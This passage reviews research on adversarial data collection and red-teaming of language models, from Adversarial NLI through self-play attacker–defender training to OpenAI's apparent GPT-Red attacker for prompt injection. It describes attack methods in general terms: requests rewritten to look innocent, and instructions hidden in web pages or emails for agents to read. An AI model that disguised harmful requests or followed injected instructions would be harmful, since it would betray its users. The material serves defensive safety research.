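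The off-policy risk is 50% here because half of the stored responses agree with the user. It would be 50% for any model, since the formula does not involve the model. Ranking accuracy depends on the model, but it is a different quantity. The bound does not help either. The total variation distance is 0.999, so the bound allows a difference of almost 2 between two risks that can differ by at most 1. The bound will usually be this loose for long responses, because two models rarely write exactly the same text.

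Both formulas use the same prompts, whereas red-teaming also changes the prompts. If a model fails on one ordinary prompt in 10,000, random sampling takes 10,000 prompts on average to find a failure, and a good search may take far fewer. But the search's success rate measures how easily someone can make the model fail, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see it fail.

### Data collected against one model

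Researchers began collecting data against particular models before chatbots were common. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers kept trying new statements until the model got one wrong or they ran out of tries, and other people checked the right answer. The first round targeted BERT, a language model from 2018. For each of the next two rounds, the team trained a stronger model, a version of BERT's successor RoBERTa, on the earlier results and targeted that. The share of statements that exposed a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. It was 8.6% in the third, which added new kinds of text.

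Many of the failures carried over to other models. BERT scored 0% on the first round's test set, which contained only statements it had got wrong. A RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6% on that set, compared with about 91% on an ordinary test. BERT did even worse on RoBERTa's failures, scoring 28.9% on the second round's test set, where guessing would give 33%. Training on another model's failures helped BERT with its own. When Nie and colleagues added the second round's data to BERT's training, its score on its own first-round failures rose from 44.2% to 57.3%, though it also had far more training data.

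Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, tested how the choice of target model affects the data. Their writers asked questions about short passages and kept only the questions that the target answered wrongly. The team collected 12,000 questions against each of BERT, RoBERTa and the older, weaker BiDAF. Questions that beat the stronger models shared fewer words with the passage and were harder for people too. The team then trained models on 10,000 questions from one of these sets or on 10,000 ordinary questions.

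| Training questions | BERT's score on questions that beat BERT | RoBERTa's score on questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Beat BiDAF | 48.8 | 39.9 |
| Beat BERT | 47.9 | 38.8 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 45.9 | 41.0 |

*Scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the right one, out of 100.*

RoBERTa gained 18.9 points from training on questions it had got wrong and 17.8 from training on questions BiDAF had got wrong. BERT gained slightly more from BiDAF's failures than from its own. RoBERTa's own failures had a clearer advantage when the training data also included the full set of ordinary questions, raising its score by 19.2 points compared with 15.7 for BiDAF's. BiDAF failed to learn from its own failures, and did worse on them after that training than after training on ordinary questions.

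Some of these failures were specific to a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model with the same design and data but a different random seed. The retrained models gave exactly the right answer to 12% to 19% of the test questions that the originals had always got wrong.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions about the same passages. After training on the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the test questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected against RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. ELECTRA did no better on such adversarial tests after training on questions written to fool it.

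The benefit mostly disappeared on other kinds of text. On 12 outside datasets, training on adversarial questions usually led to worse results than training on ordinary ones. BERT answered 35.1% of a set of biomedical questions correctly after training on ordinary questions, but 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. It reached 30.3% when the training set also included the writers' failed attempts to fool it. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model affected the data more than succeeding did. Keeping only the successes may concentrate the data on a few unusual types of question.

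Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they collected statements about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds, with writers working against no model, a fixed model or a model retrained after every round. They tested the results on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model. Training on data written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on data written against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on data written without one, and data written against the fixed model gave results between the two.

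The team also trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. It reached 83.1% accuracy with the ordinary data, 84.6% with data collected against the fixed model and 85.8% with data collected against the updated one. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the updated model's data than with the ordinary data, so a good part of the advantage carried over. But on two outside datasets, all three kinds of data gave similar results. More rounds helped with new statements about the same paragraphs but did not solve the problem that Kaushik and colleagues found.

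### Language models as attackers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had people attack language models of three sizes and four types, and it released the 38,961 attacks. Human attackers are slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the search. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of the answers as offensive. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), automated methods have often relied on fixed, generic scoring criteria, which led attackers away from the target's actual weaknesses.

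Training on the failures found changes the target, so the attacker has to change too. *MART* (2023) updates both models in each round. The attacker writes new prompts for the current target, and the target trains to handle them safely. After several rounds, the rate of unsafe responses had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model, but by only 53.7% according to human judges. Part of the improvement may therefore have been specific to what the reward model measured.

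Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, update both sides continuously, with one model playing both roles:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should look innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
2. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
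3. A classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns rewards for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for the outcome is based on making the defender get these wrong.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

Half of the starting requests are harmless, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

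In the basic game, the defender tries to raise the average safety reward and the attacker tries to lower it. That average is

$$V = \sum_{a} \pi_A(a) \sum_{d} \pi_D(d \mid a)\, r(a,d)$$

where $\pi_A(a)$ is the probability that the attacker sends prompt $a$, $\pi_D(d \mid a)$ is the probability that the defender answers it with $d$, and $r$ is the safety reward, which is negative for unsafe responses. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe on every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. They assume that a plain refusal earns zero, so at equilibrium the defender must earn at least zero on average. If some prompt gave it less, the attacker could gain by always sending that prompt. However, this only guarantees responses that the reward model considers safe, and real training may never reach the equilibrium.

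To test how much new attacks help, they compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attack prompts. The defender wrote its own new responses in both cases, so this is close to a direct comparison of stored and new prompts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Stored attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
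| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Stored attacks, with fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

*The first two columns of figures give attack success rates on two test sets. The fine-tuning used the model's own ordinary responses to preserve its general ability.*

Self-play reduced the model's vulnerability to WildJailbreak attacks about twice as much as stored prompts did, but the advantage shrank once the team added fine-tuning, and it disappeared on the DAN set. Without the fine-tuning, self-play also used about 50% more training samples. Playing the attacker may have taught the model something about defence, so newer prompts may not explain the whole difference. Even after self-play with fine-tuning, an attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

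The search also finds less varied failures if the target never changes. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Training does little to push an attacker toward new tactics while one keeps working, so a long search against a frozen model can produce thousands of examples of much the same failure.

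*ACEA* (2026) lists several newer methods that train attackers and defenders together. Some use one model for both roles, while others use two so that the opposing goals do not interfere with each other. Their results are hard to compare because, as *ACEA* points out, the field lacks a common test that can pair any attacker with any defender.

### How OpenAI tests successive models

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a trained attacker on its production models. It focuses on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders at once, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. It can try an attack on a defender, see the result and revise the attack before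 submitting it. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the injected instructions and finishing its original task.

OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 partly on attacks from GPT-Red or its forerunners. For GPT-5.6, its newest model when the paper appeared, the team split a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained on the less successful half, and kept the other half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and up to 89% in one.

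For each new model since GPT-5.3, the team also has the attacker develop new attacks in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. The attacker's success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This is a better audit than replaying old attacks, because the attacker can adapt. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so it may be less robust to an attacker with a different style. The team also tests its models on attacks written by people.

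Other developers may instead base safety training on fixed sets of adversarial prompts, which *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes as the typical approach. *MTSA* (2025), for example, takes about 2,000 attack goals from five public datasets.

### Whether a shared set of prompts is enough

If models fail in similar ways, developers could find failures once and share them. The question-answering results and the evidence that capable models' errors are correlated both support this. But sharing prompts is very different from sharing responses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) suggests another option, keeping the trained attacker and using it on new models.

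| What developers reuse | Who writes the bad responses | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Another model | Mistakes that only the target makes |
| Prompts only | The target | Failures that no stored prompt triggers |
| The attacker | The target | Failures that the attacker cannot find |

The target can train on its own errors even if every prompt comes from a public dataset. Wang and colleagues' safest models, for example, trained on their own responses to SafeRLHF prompts. The older studies also support sharing prompts rather than responses. People supplied the right answer to each question, and the training data contained none of the models' wrong answers. RoBERTa gained from training on questions that BiDAF got wrong, but this does not show that another model's bad responses would have helped it.

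Failures seem to carry over better from stronger models to weaker ones than the other way. BERT did worse on the failures of RoBERTa, the stronger model, than RoBERTa did on BERT's. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI replayed GPT-Red's attacks on a range of GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. This is a weakness of shared prompts, because developers usually use public sets of older models' failures on newer models.

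Attacks also transfer only partly between models of similar age. The OpenAI team trained an early attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that beat each defender on the other eight. Only some worked, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model. A model can also learn to resist a fixed set of attacks without becoming much safer in general. Liu and colleagues' defender soon resisted almost all of its stored training attacks, but half of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded.

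A shared prompt set is therefore an easy way to start collecting a model's own errors, but a low failure rate on it is weak evidence that few remain. Suppose 1,000 old prompts produce 50 failures in a new model. Those 50 responses are real errors and useful for training, but we cannot infer from the 5% rate what a new search would find. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by training a separate attacker against each defended model.

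### Measuring how fast prompts go out of date

A prompt set can remain a hard test for years. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes testing large language models on the third round of Adversarial NLI five years after its release. Other sets stop being hard sooner. RoBERTa scored 73.2 on the questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly, close to the human score of 78.5.

To measure the rate for current models, researchers could run the same attacker, with the same budget, against several successive versions of one model, then replay every resulting prompt set on every version. They would divide an old set's success rate by that of a new search on the same version. If the old prompts work 10% of the time and a new search works 12% of the time, the model has mostly become more robust. If the new search instead works 60% of the time, the old prompts are out of date.

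The comparison needs two controls. First, researchers should replay each set several times on the version it came from, because attackers keep prompts that happened to work. A prompt that succeeds 30% of the time may enter the set after one lucky attempt and then fail in most replays, even though the model has not changed. Second, they should include versions that never trained on the old prompts. Otherwise, a falling success rate might only mean that the model had learned those prompts.

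A further experiment would test whether old prompts work as well as new ones for training. One copy of the newest version would train on old prompts and another on the same number of new prompts, with each copy writing its own responses. A different attacker would then search both copies for failures. If they resisted it equally well, developers could keep training on old prompts even after those prompts had stopped being a good test.
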